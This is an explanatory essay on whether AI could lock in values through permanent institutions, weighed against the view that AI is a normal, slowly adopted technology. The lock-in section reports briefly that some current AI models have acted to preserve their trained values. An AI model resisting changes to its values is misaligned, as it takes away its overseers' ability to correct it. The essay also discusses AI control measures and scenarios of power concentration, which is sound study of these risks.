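Ageing and death also bring change, because new leaders and new generations have different views. AGI systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. Medicine might also end ageing in people. It's unclear how much an end to ageing would matter. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age.

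New technology can favour new values. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These disruptions would stop if a society reached technological maturity, the point at which it has invented everything important. They might stop mattering sooner, because a coalition that already controlled most of the world's wealth and weapons could survive an invention that gave its opponents some advantage.

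The remaining cause is rebellion. Soldiers and police have often led coups or stood aside when they could have stopped one. If loyal AI systems replaced them, a ruler would no longer depend on their cooperation. The loss of this dependence is also a central concern of the gradual disempowerment argument. Rebels have sometimes defeated even a state's loyal supporters, so an institution would also need overwhelming strength and good surveillance to prevent that.

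Using AI to watch everyone would have been unaffordable in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about 10 dollars an hour that year. At that price, one AI system for each of eight billion people would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, several times the world's annual output. But they cite past rates at which the price of computing fell by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even the slowest of these rates would reduce the bill to about 20 trillion dollars a year after twenty years. They also doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, establishing a rival power, or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

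Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds other sources of change that technology could reduce, such as natural disasters and rulers' limited knowledge of what is happening in their own countries. He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can close itself at any point and may then never reopen. If an open society has a 0.1 percent chance each year of locking in its values, the chance that it will have done so is 63 percent after a thousand years and over 99 percent after five thousand.

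This result assumes that the yearly risk of lock-in stays the same. If the risk halved every century because societies learned to guard against it, the chance of lock-in ever happening would be only about 18 percent. Finnveden and colleagues would say that such a society had also stabilised something, since it would have made certain futures permanently unlikely. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and says he is far from confident about it.

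### Storing values without loss

Written records such as the Bible preserve their writers' words, but nobody can ask those writers about a moral problem that arose after their time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would remove this limit, because an institution could store an entire artificial mind that had learned its founders' values in detail and could apply them to new cases. The mind would be stored as a computer file, which is easy to copy exactly, and error correction can keep the copies accurate.

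The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record and trusts whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy fails independently with probability 0.01, the majority is wrong only when two or three copies fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, at least three would have to fail, and the probability drops to about 0.00001. Each extra pair of copies takes the same amount of additional resources but makes the risk many times smaller.

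In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden calculated how to preserve a petabyte of data, or a million gigabytes, for a billion years. The calculation uses a typical error rate for computer memory, about 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits per day. A single bit stored once would have a 0.4 percent chance of surviving unchanged. If the computer kept three copies of every bit and reset all three to the majority value each day, almost every bit would survive, but the petabyte would still contain a million or more errors. With five copies, the entire petabyte would have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving without an error.

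An earthquake or a careless deletion could still destroy a whole data centre. Finnveden therefore spreads the copies across five sites, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being lost on any day and each replaced within a day. The chance that the five sites never all fail on the same day in a billion years is about 99.96 percent. Keeping twenty-five copies, five at each site, would be expensive for all of a civilisation's data but cheap for a few crucial files.

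These calculations assume that somebody keeps supplying electricity and new hardware, and that copies fail independently. If there were also a 0.001 chance of a fault that corrupted every copy at once, all three copies would fail with probability about 0.0013, and adding more copies could not bring that below 0.001. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors, and they rely on distance between the sites to guard against larger accidents.

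### Why learning could still change the values

Error correction keeps a stored file the same, but an AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning might change its values even if its hardware ran perfectly. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and the same may be true of AGI. If so, developers couldn't preserve its values just by protecting a separate file of goals.

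The meaning of a goal can also become unclear as the world changes. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, points out that AI systems are much cheaper to produce than people. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy an election. An AI system instructed in an earlier age to preserve democracy would have to decide whether other AI systems may vote, and its instructions might not contain the answer even if they had been copied perfectly.

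Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for important decisions the institution could restart the original version of its AI system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution. Because the way someone presents a case can influence the answer, the institution could restart many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions.

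Constantly restarting all the AI systems would make competent work impossible. An AI working as an engineer, for example, may need to think about a design for months. Less experienced copies could supervise it and approve each new design without studying the problem as deeply. The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies, examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty, and regularly return those doing routine work to an earlier state. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures could be seriously unethical if the AI systems had interests of their own.

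If an argument kept changing the values of systems that encountered it, the institution could ban the argument. It could even stop all work in philosophy, or stop technological progress so that fewer unfamiliar problems arose. Finnveden and colleagues accept that careful moral reflection might lead every institution to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different values.

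A participant in the online discussion imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new method would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument depends on a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, and the method actually produces something else. A majority vote would not help, because every voter would make the same mistake, and it's hard to see how anyone could design a filter to catch mistakes that nobody recognises. Finnveden replied that an institution could be extremely conservative and give none of its systems any work that resembled ethics or philosophy, but thought this was a bad idea.

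The case for permanence is therefore strongest for institutions willing to stop learning. Such an institution would be safe only if it had no serious rivals, because a rival that kept learning would eventually overtake it. The third step in the argument thus depends heavily on the fourth. Some current AI models have acted to preserve their trained values, so a degree of resistance to change may also arise without anyone planning it.

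### Why MacAskill thinks lasting effects are fairly likely

*AGI and Lock-in* leaves open whether anyone would build a permanent institution. MacAskill argues that events in the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to have effects that last for a large part of civilisation's future. He assumes that AGI will probably arrive this century and lead to very rapid technological progress, so many of the relevant inventions would come within years or decades of one another.

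Some of these inventions would let people choose the values of those who come after them. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and designers will be able to choose what those systems want. A dictator would then not need secret police, because the population could be designed to approve of the regime. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Moral progress may depend on young people forming their own opinions. A society that designed its successors to share its current moral views could lose that source of change while believing it was only raising them well.

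People might also modify themselves to make their beliefs or values permanent. A religious believer could choose to become so certain of a doctrine that no later evidence could cause doubt. Social pressure might lead many people to do something similar, such as making themselves unable to reconsider a view their community regards as hateful. Such a choice could be hard to undo if it also removed the desire to undo it, as when someone chooses both to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. These choices would matter most if the people who made them also lived and held power for a very long time.

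MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a single world power. A country could use AGI to enforce its constitution within its borders, and two countries could sign a treaty that their military and police AI systems would enforce. A lasting balance of power might also result if defence became much easier than attack, especially between distant star systems. Whoever first claimed a star system could then keep it indefinitely.

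An institution also doesn't need to be permanent at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who are likely to hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. A temporarily secure regime can make itself permanently secure this way, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the American founders may have begun such a process, since liberal values from their constitution have lasted about 250 years and might one day guide institutions that AGI enforces.

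MacAskill's idea of escape velocity requires the risk of losing power to keep shrinking from one stage to the next. If leaders had a 10 percent chance of losing power at every stage, they would have only a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages, and they would eventually fall even if each stage lasted twice as long as the one before. If the risk instead started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, their chance of holding power forever would be about 81 percent.

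MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future will be either very good or worthless, with an even chance of each. Cutting the variance by a third would change those odds to about 79 to 21, with either outcome becoming the more likely one. The estimate is a personal judgement, and even if it's right, most of the uncertainty about the future would remain at the end of the century.

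MacAskill cites past campaigns against rival beliefs as evidence that people would try to lock in their values. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. This is good evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they can do so for long. The Catholic Church later faced a much larger challenge from Protestantism, which spread with the help of the printing press, an invention Innocent could not have planned for.

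### Would a permanent institution decay?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AGI would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can already outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't age, but it tends to get worse as programmers keep changing it.

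Hanson explains this decay in the essay *Will World Government Rot?* Programmers add features to software and adapt it to new hardware, usually without an overall plan. Parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, so each further change takes more work. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but people almost always replace a large system eventually. Laws become more tangled in a similar way, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did.

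Human organisations change partly because new people join and bring different values. An institution run by copies of the same AI system would avoid that source of change, so software is a better comparison. Software decays as people adapt it to a changing world. This happens even if its files are copied perfectly, so error correction cannot prevent it. The institution could restart its original AI systems, but they would have to work with laws, machines and records that had grown more complicated since.

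Decay might not restore people's ability to change course. An old software system becomes harder to change before anyone replaces it, and the replacement usually comes from people outside it. A decaying world government might likewise become more rigid for a long time and then collapse, with no rival to take over. That would limit how long lock-in could last, but it would do little to help the people living under the government before it collapsed.

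Hanson's evidence doesn't show the falling risk that MacAskill's idea of escape velocity requires. Research Hanson cites suggests that the rate at which firms die doesn't depend on their age. With a constant 1 percent risk each year, a firm would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century but only about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years. He later added research by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which suggests that premodern states decayed with age. People ran all these organisations, so AGI might change this, but those who expect it to do so have no example of an institution that became steadily safer.

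### Competition and the danger of a central power

Hanson also argues that immortal beings could go on competing with one another. He thinks MacAskill's most dramatic predictions require one power to take over the world while keeping its own values stable. The only remotely plausible way he sees for this to happen is for a single AI system to very quickly become more capable than all of humanity combined, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

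Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. But he gives several ways it might end. A lead of a few months in AI could amount to several centuries of scientific progress, the great powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Competition could also narrow values without anybody choosing the result. If populations grew until everyone had to work constantly to survive, the most productive and aggressive beings might come to occupy most of the galaxy. Hanson accepts that long competition in a stable universe could favour a small set of values, though he expects a central power to narrow values much faster. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, both outcomes could count as value lock-in, so continued competition doesn't rule it out.

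Hanson's most important objection is to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill's earlier book proposed a "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which a safe and stable society would work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. It also suggested international limits to keep any one country from becoming too populous. MacAskill recognised the paradox that a society might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of its values. Hanson replied that a power strong enough to enforce such limits worldwide could itself become the permanent ruler.

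MacAskill partly accepts this in a 2025 essay. He lists global concentration of power among the main causes of lasting lock-in, and notes that even a world government that wasn't a dictatorship would have no outside rivals pushing it to change. That strengthens Hanson's objection to a central remedy, but it doesn't show that leaving countries to compete would be safer.

Goldstein and Salib think the more important question is how a dominant institution could arise at all. No government or company in history has had the uncontested economic and military dominance that the fourth step assumes. Liberal democracies divide power through elections, courts and individual rights, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the many groups in them would agree to give up those protections. Groups with different values might let AGI enforce a compromise between them, but they can already make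 binding agreements through contracts and laws, and may not want a compromise that lasts forever.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AGI leads naturally to a single permanent ruler. It is weaker against MacAskill's other routes, in which separate countries each entrench their own institutions. It also applies mainly if AGI arises in liberal democracies and they remain democratic while adopting it. Goldstein and Salib add that AI systems with goals of their own might conflict with a ruler who depended on them, which would limit the ruler's power but might not return any of it to other people.

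Goldstein and Salib see democracy as a form of error correction. Voters don't have to know the best policy in advance. They only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, and every policy remains provisional because the losing side can win next time. Digital error correction, by contrast, restores the original whenever something departs from it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest combining the two in an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting. To keep control, voters would also need the power to change the AI systems that enforced this arrangement, including their instructions about what counts as a valid vote.

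## The view that AI is an ordinary technology that institutions absorb slowly

Gradual disempowerment and permanent institutions would both require people to hand a great deal of work and authority to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that handover to take decades and to leave people in control, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive gradually and will depend on what people and organisations do with it. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

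Some readers dislike calling AI "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect (2025), was sympathetic to the argument but worried about the word, and Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejected the label in a talk on AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Their original essay combines a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it, and some of the advice could remain sound even if the prediction failed.

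### Why better AI need not mean faster change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through society, and may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a laboratory trains a new model, a company builds a legal research tool with it, and law firms adopt the tool.

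Suppose invention takes one year, product development four and diffusion fifteen. Making invention instantaneous would cut the total only from twenty years to nineteen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say their argument would apply even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. But their argument assumes that AI can't speed up the later stages. If AI also connected new products to a firm's records and trained its staff, diffusion might take less than fifteen years.

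They expect the later stages to stay slow for several reasons. The program AlphaZero learned games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to learn how each sector, or even each firm, works.

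Caution further slows the adoption of the most consequential uses. Narayanan and Kapoor had previously listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as judging the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

Even an enthusiastic adopter of AI may not replace its experts. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, has adopted more than 250 AI models since then, mainly in radiology. According to Prospect, it also has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction. We can't tell from one hospital what will happen as the models improve, but its staff found ways to use AI without giving up human skill.

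### How factories adopted electricity

The main historical comparison, electrification, comes from Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. In 1899 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, an online summary of David's research.

Factory owners at first used electricity much as they had used steam. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. In an early electric arrangement called group drive, a motor turned a shaft that served a group of machines. The machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them, so the change saved owners little.

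The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work and design the building around a production line. They also had to organise, hire and train workers differently, which they learned to do through experiments across many industries. Unit drive became dominant in the 1920s, almost forty years after Edison opened the station. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in that decade.

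AI may not take as long as electricity did. Most offices can use it on computers they already own, without waiting for new buildings. They still have to learn how to organise work around it, and the history of electricity suggests this can take many years.

Slow absorption can still lead to lock-in. A factory owner who had removed the drive shafts and rearranged the machines for electricity couldn't return to steam without rebuilding the factory. The reorganisation that delayed the gains also made electricity hard to give up. If AI follows the same pattern, its light use in many workplaces today is weak evidence of how much they will depend on it in twenty years. The delay would still be valuable because it would give people time to choose the terms on which they use AI.

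### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI system takes. They expect reviewers would start approving everything without thought, or their employer would lose business to a less careful rival. They instead recommend methods that engineers already use on other complex systems. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring can alert staff when it behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, while a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a preset limit. Regulators introduced such circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed.

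They borrow the computer security rule that a system should have access only to what its task requires. They also want AI systems designed so that their actions can be reversed where possible, which would make mistakes easier to correct. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to help keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media went differently. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds cause, so companies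 had less reason to make them safer.

No set of controls will catch everything, so the essay more broadly recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and keep functioning. It therefore opposes policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. If many products relied on the same model, a single flaw could affect all of them, as happened when malicious programs spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The essay favours competition and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. It acknowledges that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advises governments to be ready to change course.

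Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, surveillance and concentrated power very seriously, but think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They explicitly leave out military AI, which is a large omission for the question of long-term control because both the gradual disempowerment argument and the case for permanent institutions rely on AI replacing soldiers.

### Is AI harder to embed than earlier technologies?

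AI's generality makes it hard for a society to choose how AI becomes part of its laws, training and everyday routines. Electricity also has many uses, but most of them carry the same dangers, shock and fire, so one set of wiring rules can protect a whole building. The dangers of AI vary much more with its use. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the person plans to sell shoes or steal passwords, so a rule strict enough to stop the thief would also stop the shoe seller.

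Rules for whole sectors have a similar weakness. If a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, it may place the same burden on software that rejects claims as on software that reads scanned forms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that rules written too early could freeze business models and product categories. In their view, though, regulation doesn't always slow a technology down. In 2016, for example, the United States set clear requirements for small drones, and their use then grew rapidly.

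AI also changes faster than people can write rules or train staff. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet usually had to wait until they could afford a computer, and may have practised at work first. Connections were slow and there were few websites, so people's skills could grow along with the technology. AI companies can now give everyone a new capability on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes AI seem to spread faster than it does, because people who already have a capability must keep deciding whether to use it.

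Schools had to set AI policies with little evidence of how AI affects learning, and some large districts chose bans. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52, about 3 percent, that could test cause and effect, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

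Collingridge expected people to learn a technology's effects as its use spread. In education, AI use has spread, but reliable knowledge of its effects remains scarce. This is probably because a careful trial may take a full school year, and by the time the results appear, students may be using a different model in a different way. Faster change could therefore prolong the early period of ignorance Collingridge described, even as people come to rely on the technology.

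Unreliable performance adds to the problem. An AI system's failure can be harder to notice than a stopped motor, because the system may still produce plausible answers. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its developers had tested it partly on patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Today's models are far more capable, but testers can still make this kind of mistake.

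For these reasons, AI seems harder to embed well than railways or electricity. Its one advantage is that a developer can correct a model for every user within a day, whereas Spain still can't afford to change its railway gauge. But such easy changes may also soon leave a rule or training course out of date.

### Why a company might wait

Fast progress can also give a company a reason to put off reorganising its work. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company's choice between deploying AI fully now, running a small pilot, and waiting. The model uses real-options theory, which places a value on being able to decide later. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, and the model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies.

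In each period, a company's benefit from AI equals its skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's capability. The company starts with a skill of 0.8, current AI has a capability of 1, and full deployment costs 2. Experts expect next period's AI to have a capability of 1.8, but the exact figure is uncertain. The company discounts next period's benefits to 95 percent of their value.

If the company deploys now, it earns 0.8 in the first period, and experience raises its skill to 1. But it has built its system around today's AI, so it captures only part of the later improvement. If it captures 20 percent, the AI it can use next period has an expected capability of 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16. Deploying is then worth

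0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1 × 1.16 = −0.098,

which is a loss. If its system is easy to upgrade and captures 80 percent of the improvement, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.358.

A company that waits spends nothing now and can decide after seeing the new AI. But its skill stays at 0.8, so deploying would be worthwhile only if capability exceeded 2.5, which has only about a 5 percent chance in the model. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing directly, but it raises the company's skill to 1.2. Deploying is then worthwhile if capability exceeds about 1.67, which has about a 57 percent chance.

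| Expected AI capability next period | Share of progress captured by deploying now | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The last row shows the model's most surprising result, which is that a sensible company can become slower to commit and more eager to experiment when experts expect faster progress. Deploying a system that is hard to upgrade becomes slightly profitable, but a pilot becomes much more profitable. With an expected capability of 1.8, a company should deploy now if its system would capture more than about 48 percent of later progress. At 2.4, that threshold rises to about 73 percent.

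This gives companies a reason besides inertia to try AI widely without reorganising much of their work. Pilots also make early mistakes easier to reverse. But the basic model leaves out competition, and Tewari notes that a company will deploy sooner if it would lose customers by waiting. The reason to wait also weakens once progress slows or systems become easy to upgrade, so many companies could then commit within a short period.

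### Access, regular use and reorganised work

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan proposes a different measure for each stage of a technology's spread. Benchmarks measure what models can do, and uplift studies test whether products help people work. Surveys show how many people use those products, and economic indicators show whether organisations have adapted to them.

Counting AI's users and counting the hours they use it can give very different impressions. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it infrequently, and that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of the country's work hours. That averages 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

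The study behind these figures found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, reaching 40 percent of adults two years after its first mass-market product, whereas the personal computer had reached only 20 percent after three. The study also found that generative AI was ahead of the internet at a similar age. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive while many AI products are free, and that the comparison ignores how long people spent using each. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use.

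Many people with access to advanced AI have been slow to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. That changed almost at once when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and began selecting the model automatically, so the low figure had partly reflected an awkward menu. Doctors changed their habits more slowly. About 11 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12 percent in 2024.

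More recent evidence still shows a gap between using AI and reorganising work around it. Tewari cites surveys and administrative data from 2026 showing that companies were adopting AI rapidly, but that the depth of use varied greatly with size, sector and management. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But the best estimate of work hours is more than two years old, so it can't establish how much work depends on AI today.

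### Have events in 2026 overtaken the argument?

Critics reply that AI's capabilities and use have both grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. More than a billion people now use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 percent of its own code. Programming is an unusually easy case because programmers can often test the result immediately, but it shows that a skilled profession can reorganise its work in much less than a decade.

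The same critic argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Even a slow change could differ in kind from earlier ones if AI replaces human thought instead of assisting it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI as a tool, except in tasks such as chess where speed is decisive. The critic points out that people once said something similar about chess. The former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers from 1998, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer added anything.

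Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that test this disagreement. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly.

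The persuasion prediction looks weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already discounted tests involving charity because people often give willingly. But the result makes it harder to assume that human persuaders are already close to the limit.

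Narayanan and Kapoor generally reply that they never expected capabilities to stall. They called it strange that many people became more sympathetic to their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing, and said that a breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had announced a new research organisation to study what limits AI's effects on society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They acknowledge rapid progress on research tasks with answers that are easy to check, but in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents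 produced.

Some researchers think institutions will have much less time to adapt. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, on whether a rapid burst of progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, would leave institutions only about fourteen years to adapt, compared with the nearly forty years that passed before electricity transformed factories.

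Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument without accepting their safety argument. That distinction matters more after the events of 2026. Fast progress in mathematics or persuasion is weak evidence that hospitals and courts will reorganise quickly, so the economic argument remains plausible for much of society. The safety argument is more open to doubt because it rests partly on the claim that AI will not become much more capable than people working with AI.

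Slow institutions may also be bad at correcting mistakes. An agency that takes twenty years to adopt an AI system could take just as long to replace one that works badly. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by failing to modernise it have become obvious. Kapoor and colleagues now describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and criticise people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed.

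## Does AI reinforce its own spread more than earlier technologies did?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their case for slow change is more likely to fail if AI learns to improve itself. Self-improvement would give AI another way to reinforce its own spread. Railways, electricity and the internet also reinforced their own spread. AI would differ from them if it had a feedback loop they lacked, or if its loops kept strengthening after theirs had levelled off.

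A loop can favour one AI company over its rivals, which leads to lock-in to that provider, or it can favour AI in general over working without it, which leads to lock-in to AI as a whole.

### Data, revenue and computing power

Search engines improve by recording which results people click on, so the internet already had a strong feedback loop between use and quality. Railways and power companies also learned from experience, but a passenger's journey did little to improve the next locomotive. AI is more like a search engine. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes programming agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Their logs can be used to improve later work.

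If this loop were very strong, the company with the most users would stay ahead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in front. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up even though ChatGPT had a much larger audience.

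Revenue creates a second feedback loop because it pays for computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing eightfold a year.

Much of the acceleration in these figures comes from a change in the mix of companies rather than from a loop gaining strength. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

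Railways and electricity had a similar loop. Fares helped pay for new lines, and larger power stations made electricity cheaper, which attracted more customers. AI's loop is growing quickly but costs more to sustain each year. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites research showing that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. It also cites a 2024 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70 percent of capacity.

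That is roughly a threefold increase in seven years. Better chips will do more work with the same electricity, but revenue probably can't keep growing eightfold a year on a supply that grows this slowly. This loop is likely to level off, as the earlier ones did. The data centres will remain, and since most can run any company's models, they entrench AI as a whole more than they entrench a particular provider.

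### Skills, rivalry and political influence

Firms and workers also invest in skills and routines that make sense only if the technology stays. Typists did this when they learned QWERTY, and factory owners did it when they rebuilt around electric motors. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) finds the same pattern in science, where students spend years mastering established methods and then have good reason to keep using them.

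In software, firms are starting to reorganise their documents around AI. According to Schieferdecker, specifications were once written for the people building a system, but now they are also used to instruct AI agents, which derive plans and code from them and check their results against them. This reorganisation ties a firm to agents in general more than to one supplier, because another company's agents could usually read the same specifications. People could read them too, but that would help a firm stop using agents only if it still employed people who could do the work.

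Rivalry between states helped entrench some earlier technologies. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put so much money, training and industrial capacity into chemical rockets that, according to Mabrok, engineers neglected other forms of propulsion for decades, even for missions where those might have worked better. The internet grew out of research that the American military funded. With AI, both states and companies compete, and a company that holds back may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

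Yet some of the fiercest rivals have proposed restraint. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published confidential measurements of OpenAI's models, even though this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on capability limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures.

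So far these are proposals, and competing companies could find ways around them. The limits would apply mainly to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic worries companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

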